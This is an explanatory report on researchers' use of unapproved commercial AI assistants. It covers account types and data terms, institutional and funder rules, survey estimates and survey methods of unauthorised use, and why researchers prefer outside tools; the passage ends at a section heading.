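# Researchers' use of unapproved commercial AI assistants, and the policies of universities and funders

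## What counts as unauthorised use of an AI assistant in research?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions. People usually use it through AI assistants such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Le Chat (Mistral AI), which are general-purpose products that take requests in ordinary language. Many assistants now also work as agents that run commands, edit files and operate other software for the user. Researchers use them to draft and translate, search the literature, write code and analyse data, often through accounts their employers do not know about. Universities, research institutes and funders have responded by listing permitted tools, limiting the data staff may enter, banning certain tasks and requiring researchers to declare use. Whether a researcher breaks one of these rules depends much more on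 the account, the data and the task than on the model.

### Consumer accounts and institutional licences

Providers offer the same assistant under two kinds of agreement. An individual opens a consumer account, free or for a monthly fee, by accepting the provider's standard terms. An institutional licence is a contract between the provider and the employer that sets how the provider stores, uses and deletes data. A researcher who buys ChatGPT Plus still has a consumer account, even if they charge the fee to a grant.

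The contract also determines who is responsible for personal data. Under Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company is the "data controller" for an individual's account, which means it decides how and why to use personal data. When a customer processes personal data in the course of its business, the customer is the controller and Mistral processes the data on its behalf.

The best-known difference is whether the company uses people's inputs to train later models. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off by default for the organisational plans, Business, Enterprise and Edu. Mistral also sets different defaults for its assistant Le Chat, which it renamed Vibe in *Vibe gets to work* (28 May 2026), though research bodies' rules still use the old name. According to Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train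 your Artificial Intelligence models?*, training is on by default for Vibe, but users can opt out. For Enterprise customers, training is off by default and the employer's administrator controls the setting.

Paying for a personal plan may or may not change this. Mistral's pages have been inconsistent about its Pro plan. Mistral AI's *Privacy* lists Pro among the plans with no training by default, while Mistral AI's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* advises Pro users to opt out if they want to keep uploaded documents out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that even after opting out, a user who clicks "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" on an answer may release the entire conversation for training.

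Retention under the two kinds of agreement differs less than the sales material might suggest. Under both, Anthropic removes a deleted conversation from its storage systems within 30 days, but may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag a breach of its usage policy. If a consumer user allows training, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also permits the company to keep de-identified data for up to five years. Withdrawing that permission later does not remove the data from models Anthropic has already trained.

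A licence mostly gives the employer the power to set terms. OpenAI lets Enterprise and Edu customers control how long it keeps their data (OpenAI, 2026), although its guidance for administrators gives 90 days as the shortest period an Enterprise customer can set. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* mentions zero-retention agreements for its API, which other software uses to call the model. Without such an agreement, a licensed provider still keeps copies of the data for a while.

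The type of account also determines who controls deletion. The holder of a consumer account can export or erase everything in it, and the employer can do neither. A postdoc who leaves for another country therefore takes any interview data in a personal account with them. In a managed ChatGPT workspace, users have to ask their organisation to delete their accounts, and the organisation's policies on retention and access apply.

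### Forbidden, unreviewed, or no known rule

An outside tool is any assistant that the researcher's employer has not approved. The employer may have forbidden it or never reviewed it, or the researcher may not know of any rule, either because none exists or because nobody told them about it.

Whether using an unreviewed tool counts as unauthorised depends on the employer's default. *CNRS AI chat* (Boucaud, 2026), the notes of an informal laboratory meeting, reports that CNRS, France's national research centre, had presented its own assistant, Emmy, as the "single authorized AI chat" since December 2025, with some allowance for French university alternatives. On that basis, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are unauthorised there, whether or not CNRS has reviewed them. A model charter for French universities, which Wong Hee Kam (2025) presented at a webinar, is more permissive. It bars unvalidated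 and consumer tools for sensitive data, and requires users to check that a tool handles data lawfully before they use it. A researcher who asks an unreviewed assistant to explain a published method could therefore comply with the model charter but break the rule at CNRS.

A rule still applies to researchers who don't know about it, but their ignorance should affect how a sensible employer responds. Researchers can easily be unaware of which rules apply to them. CNRS pays for Emmy only for its own employees, and according to Boucaud, university employees in the same laboratory should ask their university for a tool. Two people at neighbouring desks can therefore have different approved tools and different rules.

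Survey figures often lump these situations together. Canale and Soulis (2026) collect several widely cited ones in *Detecting Shadow AI*. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. That figure measures where tools come from, so it includes people whose employers had no objection. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. This is much closer to a measure of unauthorised use, but it misses people who broke rules they didn't know about. The same study found that 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both. None of these figures is specific to researchers, and they are not interchangeable.

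Press coverage has the same problem. Eversmann (2026), in *Shadow AI Isn't a Threat*, applies "unauthorized use" to everything that staff and students adopt outside official IT channels, including cloud processors that researchers rent on a personal credit card. Eversmann reads this as a sign of unmet needs rather than rebellion, which makes "unauthorized" an odd word for it.

The usual terms, "shadow IT" and "shadow AI", deliberately cover more than rule-breaking. Shadow IT is any hardware, software or service that staff use without formal approval from the IT department. Shadow AI is the part of it that involves AI tools; Campus Technology's *The Shadow AI Threat* (2025) treats it as a subset of technologies "not vetted or approved" by IT or security teams. Because both terms depend on a lack of approval, they can apply even where no rule exists. For example, a researcher who plans a seminar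 with Claude at an institute with no AI policy is using shadow AI without breaking any rule.

Someone can also break a rule while using an approved tool, for instance by asking it to score a grant proposal when the funder forbids that. So a count of shadow AI use may be higher or lower than the amount of unauthorised use.

### Four kinds of rule

Unauthorised use means breaking a rule that binds the researcher, and such rules come in four kinds.

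An employer's rule on tools limits which assistants staff may open for work at all. The CNRS position on Emmy is one.

A rule on data limits what researchers may enter into a given tool. It usually relies on data classification, which sorts information by sensitivity and matches each class to permitted tools. INRAE (2026), the French institute for agricultural, food and environmental research, publishes its classification as a table. For drafting documents, its staff may use Le Chat, ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot or Gemini with public data only. For more sensitive data, they must use the institute's own chatbot, ARGO, or Mistral models offered through the cloud company Outscale. A draft charter from CEA (2026), the French atomic and alternative energy commission, also matches classes of data to internal and internet services and marks some combinations as forbidden.

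Some rules forbid or limit the use of AI for a particular task, however safe the tool is. ANR (2026), the French national research funder, forbids its reviewers from using an AI assistant to evaluate any part of a proposal.

Finally, disclosure rules require researchers to say that they used AI and what they used it for. ANR asks applicants to state whether they used it for drafting, for compiling or analysing the state of the art, or for developing ideas. A researcher can breach such a rule by failing to disclose a use that is otherwise allowed.

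Universities and funders set separate rules on AI use. A university that approves an assistant permits its use under the university's own rules, perhaps with conditions about data, but cannot waive a funder's ban on using AI for a particular task. Researchers who hear that a tool is "approved" can easily assume that the approval covers more than it does.

### Why Le Chat is "public" and Emmy is "trusted"

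ANR's charter of 10 June 2026 divides generative AI into "public" and "trusted" systems. It lists Le Chat as public, along with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It lists Emmy as trusted, although Boucaud describes Emmy as an instance of Le Chat Pro that CNRS staff open with their CNRS login.

ANR's definition of "trusted" includes requirements for both the model and the data. The model should be "neutral" and respect ethical principles such as fairness. The data should stay in Europe, and nobody should reuse them. The data requirements can explain why ANR puts Emmy and Le Chat on opposite lists. The model requirements and nationality cannot, because both are the same product from the same French company, Mistral. Mistral guarantees CNRS that uploaded documents stay confidential and that it will not train on them. When individuals sign up for Le Chat, Mistral trains on their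 data by default, and its privacy policy allows it to use providers outside the EU in exceptional cases.

A user could close part of the gap by opting out of training. But the protection would then depend on a personal setting, whereas CNRS has a contractual guarantee. An employer also has no practical way to check the settings on thousands of private accounts.

INRAE draws a similar line. It permits Le Chat for public data and accepts Mistral models for more sensitive data once they run under the Outscale offer. For translation, it allows DeepL for public texts and requires DeepL Pro or a higher plan for more sensitive ones. The underlying technology in each pair is closely related, so approval depends on the terms of service rather than the model.

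Rules that list products by brand name can misclassify tools used under an institutional contract. CSIESR (2026), an association of IT services in French higher education, reports that 81 institutions have subscribed to a pilot that includes Le Chat Enterprise. ANR lists Le Chat as a public tool, but staff at these institutions use it under a contract that looks much more like Emmy's, so it could well qualify as trusted under ANR's own definition. ChatGPT Edu raises a similar problem, as well as the question of whether a university's data stay in Europe. A funder could avoid the confusion by listing contract terms and using brand names only as examples.

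### An invented example: one postdoc, four requests

Suppose a postdoc uses a personal ChatGPT Plus account to polish a published abstract, debug some code, summarise interview transcripts and draft a grant review, but the university has approved a different assistant. If the university permits only listed tools, as CNRS does, all four requests break that rule, though they otherwise have little in common.

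The abstract is already public, so it contains nothing confidential. INRAE's table would allow this use, but CNRS's position would not. If the postdoc includes the polished version in an application to ANR, they must declare the drafting help.

Whether sharing code with the assistant breaks a rule depends on what the code contains. Code from a public repository is no more sensitive than the abstract. An unpublished script may contain a password, a partner company's method or a few rows of real data that someone pasted in for testing, and sharing any of these can break a rule on data. The risk grows if the postdoc runs a coding agent in the project folder, because an agent can open files that the postdoc never meant to share. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for whether OpenAI may train on extra material from the working environment, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change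 it. The approved tool may not offer a coding agent. Staff at the CNRS laboratory meeting who asked for agent tools for programming were told that Emmy's contract did not yet include them.

Sending the interview transcripts to the assistant very probably breaks a rule on data. Interviews contain personal information, and removing names often leaves enough detail to identify someone. The postdoc may also have promised participants that the recordings would stay within the project. Switching off training does not fix this, since the transcripts have already gone to an outside company and the saved chat stays in the account until the postdoc deletes it. Moving to the approved assistant might not be enough either, because INRAE requires specific support for sensitive personal data.

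Suppose ANR sent the postdoc a grant proposal to review as an outside expert. Uploading it to a personal ChatGPT account breaks ANR's rule on data, because proposals are confidential. Asking for an assessment breaks its rule on the task, and would do so in Emmy as well. ANR allows a trusted assistant to help with drafting and translation, but it counts evaluation reports among the confidential documents that assessors must keep out of public tools. The postdoc therefore may not use the personal account even to improve the English of a report they wrote after reading and judging the proposal themselves.

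## How many researchers use AI tools their employer has not approved?

Roughly half of researchers in the United States and Europe probably use outside AI tools for some of their work. This estimate is rough because it comes from surveys of university staff in general, industrial laboratories, and a group of award-winning scientists, none of which is a good sample of researchers as a whole. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of research staff whether their use of these tools breaks a rule.

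### University staff and the 56% figure

The closest available figure for universities comes from *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, a survey report published in January 2026 by EDUCAUSE, the American association for university IT. EDUCAUSE and three other professional associations emailed the survey to higher-education staff between 29 September and 13 October 2025 and received 1,960 usable responses. Zoom, which sells an AI assistant, sponsored the report, but EDUCAUSE says Zoom had no editorial influence.

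In the six months before the survey, 94% of respondents had used AI tools for work. Fifty-six percent had worked with AI tools that their institution did not provide, and 54% knew of a policy or guideline on using AI at work.

Few of these respondents were researchers. Managers, professional staff and executives made up 87% of the sample, and faculty only 12%, or about 235 people. EDUCAUSE also sorted respondents by area of responsibility, but its categories, which included teaching and cybersecurity, did not include research. About one in ten respondents worked outside the United States.

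The 56% also covers more than AI assistants. EDUCAUSE told respondents to count software with "some features that are powered by AI", such as Canva and Acrobat. A lecturer who used an AI feature in a private Canva account to design a poster would be counted in the 56%.

Employers may allow tools they do not provide. INRAE, for example, allows ChatGPT for public data without paying for it. Only 5% of EDUCAUSE's respondents said their institution discouraged or prohibited AI tools for work, while 59% said it encouraged them. Of those who knew of a policy, 47% called it permissive and 30% neutral.

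Many respondents may have had no AI policy to break. EDUCAUSE found that 38% of executive leaders and 30% of cybersecurity and privacy staff did not know of one either, and concluded that many institutions have none. The figure for executives is better evidence because the survey reached only about 40 cybersecurity and privacy staff.

Faculty may well use outside tools more than other respondents do. Among those who wanted AI tools for work, 23% of faculty said their institution provided none of the tools they wanted, compared with 10% of respondents overall.

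### Academic researchers

For *Faculty Orientations Shape Adoption of AI in Research and Teaching* (2026), Atherton, Descamps and colleagues in autumn 2025 invited all 572 members of the Cottrell community to take a survey. The members are physical scientists who do research and who won a competitive American award for research and teaching early in their careers. The team received 116 responses (about 20%) and kept the 90 that were at least half complete. Of these 90 respondents, 52 (58%) used free versions of commercial tools, 33 used paid or enterprise versions, and 20 did not use AI.

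A free version of a commercial tool normally means a consumer account, so the 58% is probably the best available figure for consumer accounts among academic scientists. The "paid or enterprise" category is much less useful because it combines subscriptions that professors buy privately with institutional licences, and that distinction is the one that matters to an employer. The two groups also overlap. If only 70 people used AI, at least 15 of them must have used both free and paid versions. None of these answers shows whether the employer objected.

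An internal survey at the University of Cape Town can help describe one research group, but it cannot support a wider estimate. For *AI Integration in Social Science Research*, Sekgala, Leon and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire in June and July 2025 to the 85 people on the mailing list of the university's Centre for Social Science Research. Of the 25 who replied, most of them academic staff, 24 (96%) used AI tools in their work and 23 used ChatGPT. The paper's figure of 92% for ChatGPT is a share of all respondents; the share among AI users is 96%.

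The working paper gives two response rates, 29% of everyone on the list and 53% of the 47 people who opened the email. The lower rate is the right one for judging prevalence. The true rate of AI use at the centre could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the 60 people who did not respond used AI, to 99%, if all of them did. The results also count tools rather than accounts, so the 23 ChatGPT users could have very different permissions.

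Larger surveys of researchers mostly ask whether they use AI at all. In June 2024, Chugunova and colleagues surveyed staff at two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society. According to 190researchblog's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, 44% of the 6,215 researchers who completed the survey had used AI tools at least a few times. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. More than 80% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). These populations differ too much to show a trend, and Anthropic sells one of the products in question.

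Such figures give little more than an upper limit on the use of outside tools. Other surveys cover who pays for AI, but they are hard to apply to researchers. Epoch AI, for example, breaks down employer-provided subscriptions by occupation, but groups scientists with computing and engineering staff. None of these surveys provides the data needed to reliably compare outside-tool use between countries or disciplines.

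### Laboratory scientists: 77% or 45%?

A much more alarming figure circulates for laboratory scientists, but it contradicts its source's own data. Sapio Sciences (2026), which sells laboratory software, announced in June that 77% of scientists use "unauthorised public AI tools" in their lab work.

The survey appears in Sapio Sciences' *The Rise of the AI Lab Notebook (AILN)* (2026). Sapio commissioned the research in late 2025, according to The Medicine Maker's *The Real Reason Shadow AI Is Spreading*. The 150 respondents, half in the United States and half in Europe, all did lab work and used an electronic lab notebook, which is software for recording experiments. They worked in pharmaceutical manufacturing, biopharma research, clinical diagnostics and contract research. The sectors listed did not include university laboratories.

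Sapio's report describes its survey results briefly and does not include the questionnaire. In these descriptions, 77% of respondents use public generative AI tools "such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini", 45% use them "with accounts they created themselves", and 32% use them "via company-managed logins". The last two figures add up to 77%. Someone with a company-managed login is using a tool their employer set up, so it makes no sense to call the whole 77% unauthorised. On its blog, Sapio Sciences describes the same tools simply as "public".

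Sapio Sciences is also inconsistent about what the 45% is a share of. In January, it described the figure as a share of all the scientists surveyed, but elsewhere in the report, and on the blog, it describes the figure as a share of those who use public AI. The first reading is more likely to be correct because of the sum above. If the second were correct, nearly a quarter of the people using public tools would have neither a personal nor a company account, and about 35% of all respondents, rather than 45%, would have personal accounts.

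The choice of base also affects comparisons with other data. The trade publication R&D World wrote that Sapio's 45% "tracks closely" with the security company Netskope's 47%, but Netskope's figure is a share of people who use generative AI. If 45% of all Sapio's respondents have personal accounts, that is 58% of those who use public tools, 11 percentage points above Netskope's figure.

The Sapio survey supports only the claim that around 45% of a small group of mostly industrial laboratory staff use personal accounts. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and Sapio does not explain how it recruited respondents. The company also sells an AI lab notebook as the remedy for shadow AI. I doubt this changed how scientists answered, but it gives Sapio a reason to prefer the word "unauthorised".

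### Employees who admit breaking rules

The 44% figure for rule-breaking at work comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). A University of Melbourne team surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The university and the accounting firm KPMG funded the research, which the team conducted independently.

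The 44% covers only people who used AI in their jobs, a much smaller group than the 48,340 surveyed. About 32,000 of those surveyed were workers, according to Gillespie and Lockey's *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns*. Asked how often they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines", 56% of those who answered said never, 13% said rarely, and 31% said sometimes or more often. The 44% therefore includes people who may have done it only once.

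Since 27% of employees never used AI at work, about 32% of all employees had knowingly broken a rule at some point, and about 23% did so at least sometimes. These shares are still large, but they are well below what a reader would assume from "44% of 48,000 people".

Gillespie and colleagues also found that breaking policies and uploading sensitive material were most common among employees who reported a ban on generative AI, at 67%, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Only 6% of employees reported a ban, so the 67% comes from a small part of the sample. A ban also makes ordinary use a breach, which would raise the figure even if nobody changed their behaviour.

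These people had no generative AI policy to break, so the 33% may have been thinking of older rules on confidentiality. Some of the conduct in question, such as uploading copyrighted material, can also be a problem even without an AI policy.

The 44% figure may not hold for researchers, although Gillespie and colleagues found no differences between industries in inappropriate or complacent use once they allowed for how often people used AI. Their industries included education and training, and scientific and technical services, but these categories are broad enough to group schoolteachers with professors, and the team did not sample each industry representatively. Researchers also have more rules they could break than most office workers do, such as ethics approvals and funders' conditions.

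### Why the true rate is uncertain

Self-selection can bias an estimate in either direction. People who like AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it, but people who know they are breaking a rule have good reason not to. About 20% of the Cottrell scientists and 29% of those surveyed at Cape Town responded, so either effect could be large.

Some studies leave out non-users. In *Academics and Generative AI*, Yamamoto Ravenor (2025) looked for "policy-practice voids", or gaps between institutional rules and what academics do. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 214 academics completed a ten-item web survey in English or Japanese. Yamamoto Ravenor contacted them by email and through academic networks, asked them to forward the survey, and accepted only university teachers who had used generative AI for work. The study therefore cannot show what share of academics use generative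 AI.

The survey also cannot show how many staff break rules. In Yamamoto Ravenor's scheme, a policy takes effect only when it is clear, the institution applies it in practice, and staff are willing and able to act on it. A void exists when one of these conditions is missing, for example when academics are ready to use AI but no policy authorises it. The survey covers only the staff, and their skills and opinions are used to infer possible voids. One indicator is the number of teachers who would fully allow AI in exams, among those who are skilled with it, think it improves their teaching and feel confident detecting it. A teacher could hold that view and still follow all of their university's rules.

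Fear of admitting a breach is likely to lower the figures. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers', and the students reported less use for themselves than for others. The gap is consistent with embarrassment, though some of it could come from students overestimating their peers' use. Ling, Kale and Imas also note that survey estimates of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points.

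Published papers suggest that researchers are also reluctant to be open about AI. A team at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on disclosure. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), only about one in 40 of the papers the team suspected of AI use disclosed it. Stigma is one explanation, but authors may also not know the rule, or may think that using AI to correct their English is too trivial to mention.

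Employees' ignorance of the rules also causes errors in survey answers, which anonymity cannot fix. In the global survey, 56% of employees who used AI had done so at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Some of them will have broken a rule unknowingly and denied it, while others may report breaches that never happened because they wrongly believe their employer has banned ChatGPT. Survey researchers cannot tell how far these errors cancel out without checking the employers' actual rules.

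### How a list experiment protects respondents

A list experiment lets people admit to something without the surveyor learning which of them did it. The surveyor randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, such as "I attended a conference this year", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I have entered unpublished research data into an AI assistant through an account my employer did not provide".

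Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in how many harmless statements apply to them. Any difference between their average counts must then come from the sensitive statement:

Estimated prevalence = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If people shown a list that includes the sensitive statement say that 1.8 statements apply to them on average, and people shown the same list without it say 1.5, about 30% of people have done the sensitive thing. Someone who answers "two" does not reveal whether they have done it, because nobody knows which two statements they meant.

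The protection fails if all the statements are true of someone, since the highest possible count reveals that the sensitive one is true. Designers therefore mix statements that apply to many people with others that apply to few. *Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out two assumptions the method also depends on: adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must report their totals truthfully. A nervous respondent could still understate the total. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) lists such misreporting and faulty random assignment among the possible sources of bias.

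A list experiment protects respondents' privacy, but it is much less precise than a direct question because the harmless statements add noise. Suppose three unrelated harmless statements apply to 80%, 50% and 20% of researchers, and the sensitive one to 30%. With 1,000 respondents split evenly into two groups, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Asking the same people directly would give a margin of about three points. A list experiment at the Cape Town centre would have been too imprecise to be useful. With the 6,215 researchers in the German survey, the margin would have been about four points.

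In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used both methods with people who take part in paid online studies through Prolific. In July 2026 they asked 504 participants directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 took part in a more efficient version of the list experiment, in which everyone sees two lists and the sensitive statement appears in one of them. This gave an estimate of 14.2% (95% confidence interval 9.7% to 18.7%), and the difference from the direct question was not statistically significant.

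Donated ChatGPT histories cast doubt on the idea that the participants had little to hide. Sehgal and colleagues also examined the records of 408 participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it to help with at least one study. The groups are not directly comparable, since only about 63% of the survey sample used ChatGPT weekly. But if the 68% held for those weekly users and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, the rate in the whole sample would be about 43%, three times the list estimate.

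Forgetting could explain much of this gap. The donors had completed an average of more than 1,700 studies each, and ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of them. A person who asked it one question two years ago may honestly answer no. Anonymity doesn't help people remember, so a study of researchers should ask how often they used unapproved tools in a recent period, such as the past month, as well as whether they ever did.

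When the behaviour is plainly wrong, estimates from list experiments may differ more from those based on direct questions. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that students concealed AI-assisted cheating when asked directly. Researchers probably see entering confidential interviews into a personal account as closer to cheating than getting AI help with a paid questionnaire.

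### What a sound study would ask

A good study would sample from a list of research staff, including doctoral researchers. Aarhus University's *Survey on the use of generative AI in academic research* is a model for this. Its team emailed researchers across Danish academia a personal link, which they needed to take part, and promised to fully anonymise the responses when the survey closed. Personal links prevent enthusiasts from passing the survey around and let the team work out who did not reply. But they may worry someone about to admit a breach, so a good study would also include a list experiment.

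The questions should cover facts that respondents know, including which assistant they used in the past month, whether they or their employer opened the account, and who pays for it. They should also cover what respondents asked the assistant to do and whether they entered published text, unpublished results, personal data or a confidential proposal. "Have you used unauthorised AI?" is a poor question because respondents would have to interpret rules that many of them have never read.

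The researchers would then compare the answers with each employer's written rules at the time, and with any funder's rules that applied. They should separately ask respondents what they believe the rules are, because an employer will struggle to choose a response if it cannot tell who is knowingly ignoring a ban and who has never heard of it. An email from the IT department might be enough to stop someone who did not know about the ban.

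A list experiment could cover the most sensitive items, such as entering confidential data into a personal account. It gives estimates only for groups, so it could show whether such use is more common at institutes with a ban, but could not identify individuals. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) shows how to recover some of the precision a list experiment loses by also asking the question directly. The survey can then count everyone who admits the behaviour and use the list experiment to estimate how many of the others have done it.

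Donated chat histories would be more accurate than memory, as the Prolific study shows, but they would be a poor way to measure unapproved use. A researcher who had put patient interviews into ChatGPT would have to disclose them again to donate the chat history, and those with the most serious breaches would be the least likely to volunteer.

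## Why do researchers prefer outside tools to the ones they are given?

The usual explanation is that outside tools perform better. This explains their use well for programming, data analysis and mathematical proof, but less well for reading and writing, which make up over half of the average scientist's requests in OpenAI's records. Many researchers use outside tools simply because their employer gives them no assistant, or because they had already used ChatGPT for years when an approved one arrived.

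### What users say about the two kinds of tool

No survey appears to have measured how many researchers pass over an assistant they were given because of its performance. The closest evidence comes from Yang, Wang and Schaub's *Privacy Perceptions in the Use of ChatGPT Across Different Contexts*, which surveyed 260 students, staff and faculty at the University of Michigan, a university that runs its own assistants. Respondents preferred commercial tools for accuracy and efficiency, but rated the university's tools higher on privacy, transparency and ethical standards.

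They also rated paid tools such as ChatGPT Plus higher for performance and satisfaction (p = 0.00089). Such a difference would very rarely arise by chance alone, but the p-value does not measure its size. The sample includes students as well as researchers, and some people who rate ChatGPT higher may still use the university's tool for work.

Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025) surveyed 66 employees of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, about half of them in science divisions, for *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*. Argonne had built an internal chatbot called Argo. Three respondents thought Argo was safer but preferred the features of commercial tools. Three people are too few to show how common this view is, but their answers match the Michigan pattern. If many researchers think this way, telling them that the approved tool is safer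 will not change much, because they already believe it.

Some people use outside tools because their employer does not offer the ones they want. Among EDUCAUSE's respondents who wanted AI tools for work, 39% said their institution provided all of them, and 51% said it provided only some. The second group could include a biologist who has Copilot and wants a coding agent, or an administrator who simply likes ChatGPT.

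Interviews with workers outside research show that people can have specific reasons for preferring outside tools. In the BBC's *Why employees smuggle AI into work*, a software engineer whose company provides GitHub Copilot prefers Cursor because it completes many lines of code at a time. A product manager with approved access to Gemini uses ChatGPT, despite a ban, to test plans from different customers' perspectives and to summarise competitors' videos.

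In industrial laboratories, the provided software may not include an AI assistant. In a Sapio survey reported by The Medicine Maker, only 5% of scientists could analyse experimental results independently in their official tools, and 56% found their electronic lab notebook slowed them down. These scientists were comparing ChatGPT with record-keeping software, so their answers are weak evidence of how a university's chatbot compares with a commercial one.

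### What makes one tool perform better than another

"Performance" covers several properties of a tool, and an IT department can check each separately. The most obvious is the model. The University of Michigan's *U-M GPT In Depth* lists two models in the same approved tool: GPT-4.1, whose knowledge stops in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose knowledge runs to June 2026. A researcher who compares GPT-4.1 in that tool with a current model in ChatGPT may conclude that the university's tool is poor, even though its menu includes a much newer model.

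Answers also depend on the model's reasoning setting. Many models can work through a problem at length before they answer, which tends to help with mathematics and code but takes longer and costs more. Michigan recommends its faster, conversational models for jobs such as translation, summaries and basic coding. An employer that pays for each request has a reason to choose a low reasoning setting, so two people using nominally the same model can get quite different answers.

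A fair benchmark comparison would take both models' scores from the same source, using the version and reasoning setting that staff get. A leaderboard score for a model at its highest setting can overstate how well a university's chatbot will perform. Model benchmarks also leave out most other differences between two products.

One reason is the amount of text a tool accepts. Models measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. At Michigan, GPT-4.1 has a window of 128,000 tokens, or very roughly 95,000 English words. Sonnet 5.5 has a window of a million tokens. If a journal article runs to 8,000 words, the smaller window holds about a dozen articles and the larger one about ninety. The difference doesn't matter for polishing an abstract, but it determines whether the material for a literature review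 fits. OpenAI's own programming interface accepts about a million tokens for GPT-4.1, so the lower limit comes from how Michigan offers the model rather than from the model itself.

Approved tools can also handle files and past work less conveniently, sometimes because of the protections that make them safe. Argo did not store conversations, so users who wanted to return to one had to copy it or download a transcript before they left. Anyone working away from the laboratory had to connect through its private network first. In a case study of Microsoft's Copilot tools in British higher education, QAA, the sector's quality agency, lists the Excel version among the features Microsoft needs to develop further. QAA also reports that many users struggled to write effective prompts, so some disappointment with a provided tool may come from lack of practice.

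Web search creates a similar conflict between usefulness and control. The University of Manchester tells staff that their data stay in the university's environment except when Copilot Chat searches the web. A cautious employer could switch search off for that reason, but an assistant that relied only on GPT-4.1's built-in knowledge would miss every paper published after May 2024.

Coding agents are probably the biggest reason researchers prefer outside tools. With an ordinary chatbot, a researcher asks for code, copies it into another program, runs it, and pastes the error message back. An agent does these steps itself and can keep going until the analysis runs. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* describes a research product that works on the user's own machines and can send heavy jobs to a laboratory's computing cluster. A better chat model does little for a researcher who wants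 these abilities. CNRS's Emmy, for example, did not include agents when staff asked for them.

Usage limits can lead researchers to prefer either outside tools or the ones they are given. An employer may ration access to expensive models, but personal subscriptions have limits too, and an agent working on a literature review can use up several hours' allowance in a couple of prompts.

An approved tool can match outside tools on at least some of these points. In its comparison with ChatGPT Plus and Pro, the University of Michigan says its own platform offers models from several companies, image generation, voice, custom assistants and access for programmers. But Michigan is large and wealthy, and a smaller institute may offer a single chatbot.

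### Why approved tools arrive late

Researchers usually have to request approval for other tools. Manchester gives staff Copilot Chat and expects them to need a paid version of another tool in only a "small number of cases". Staff who do must apply for a software licence and have a specific purpose, such as research on the tool itself.

IT staff then review security by checking how the provider stores data, who can see it, and how the tool connects to the university's other systems. In a separate data-protection review, the university establishes what personal information researchers will enter, where it will go, and whether the law permits this. European law requires a formal impact assessment if the processing is likely to put people at high risk.

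Next, lawyers and purchasing staff negotiate the contract, including price, liability, data retention and any use of data for training. A large purchase by a public university may also require a competitive tender. Finally, IT connects the tool to the university's login system, sets permissions and writes guidance. These steps usually happen in sequence because the lawyers need to know what the reviewers found, and a problem at any stage can send the request back.

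Universities rarely publish how long approval takes, but Argonne provides one dated example of the delay. Argo opened to the whole laboratory in January 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten months after OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4. Argonne added GPT-4 Turbo only after Wagman and colleagues had finished collecting usage data in August 2024. Some of that lag may be due to cost or technical work rather than approval.

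Companies now release models much faster than this. In January 2026, Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) described GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's model for mathematical work. By mid-November, OpenAI's *Science* page listed GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which makes at least four releases in under ten months. An institution that took ten months to approve a particular model would be about four releases behind when it made that model available.

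If an institution approves a product or platform and lets the provider update the model, it does not need a new contract for each release, though some review may still be necessary. Michigan does not allow protected health information in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and limits the model to faculty and full-time staff, which suggests that it sets conditions for each model even within its own platform. New features can cause longer delays than new models, because an agent that opens files and runs commands raises security questions that a chatbot does not.

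Delay also encourages people to start using tools without permission. The software engineer in the BBC interviews used Cursor without going through a lengthy approvals process, and advised against year-long licences because "in three months the whole landscape changes". *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of organisations that run critical infrastructure, found that slow deployment of approved tools sustained informal use. One participant said of an outside tool that "we'll probably block it" once staff had a company version, but by then staff will have had months to build their routines around it.

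### Reading and writing take up most messages

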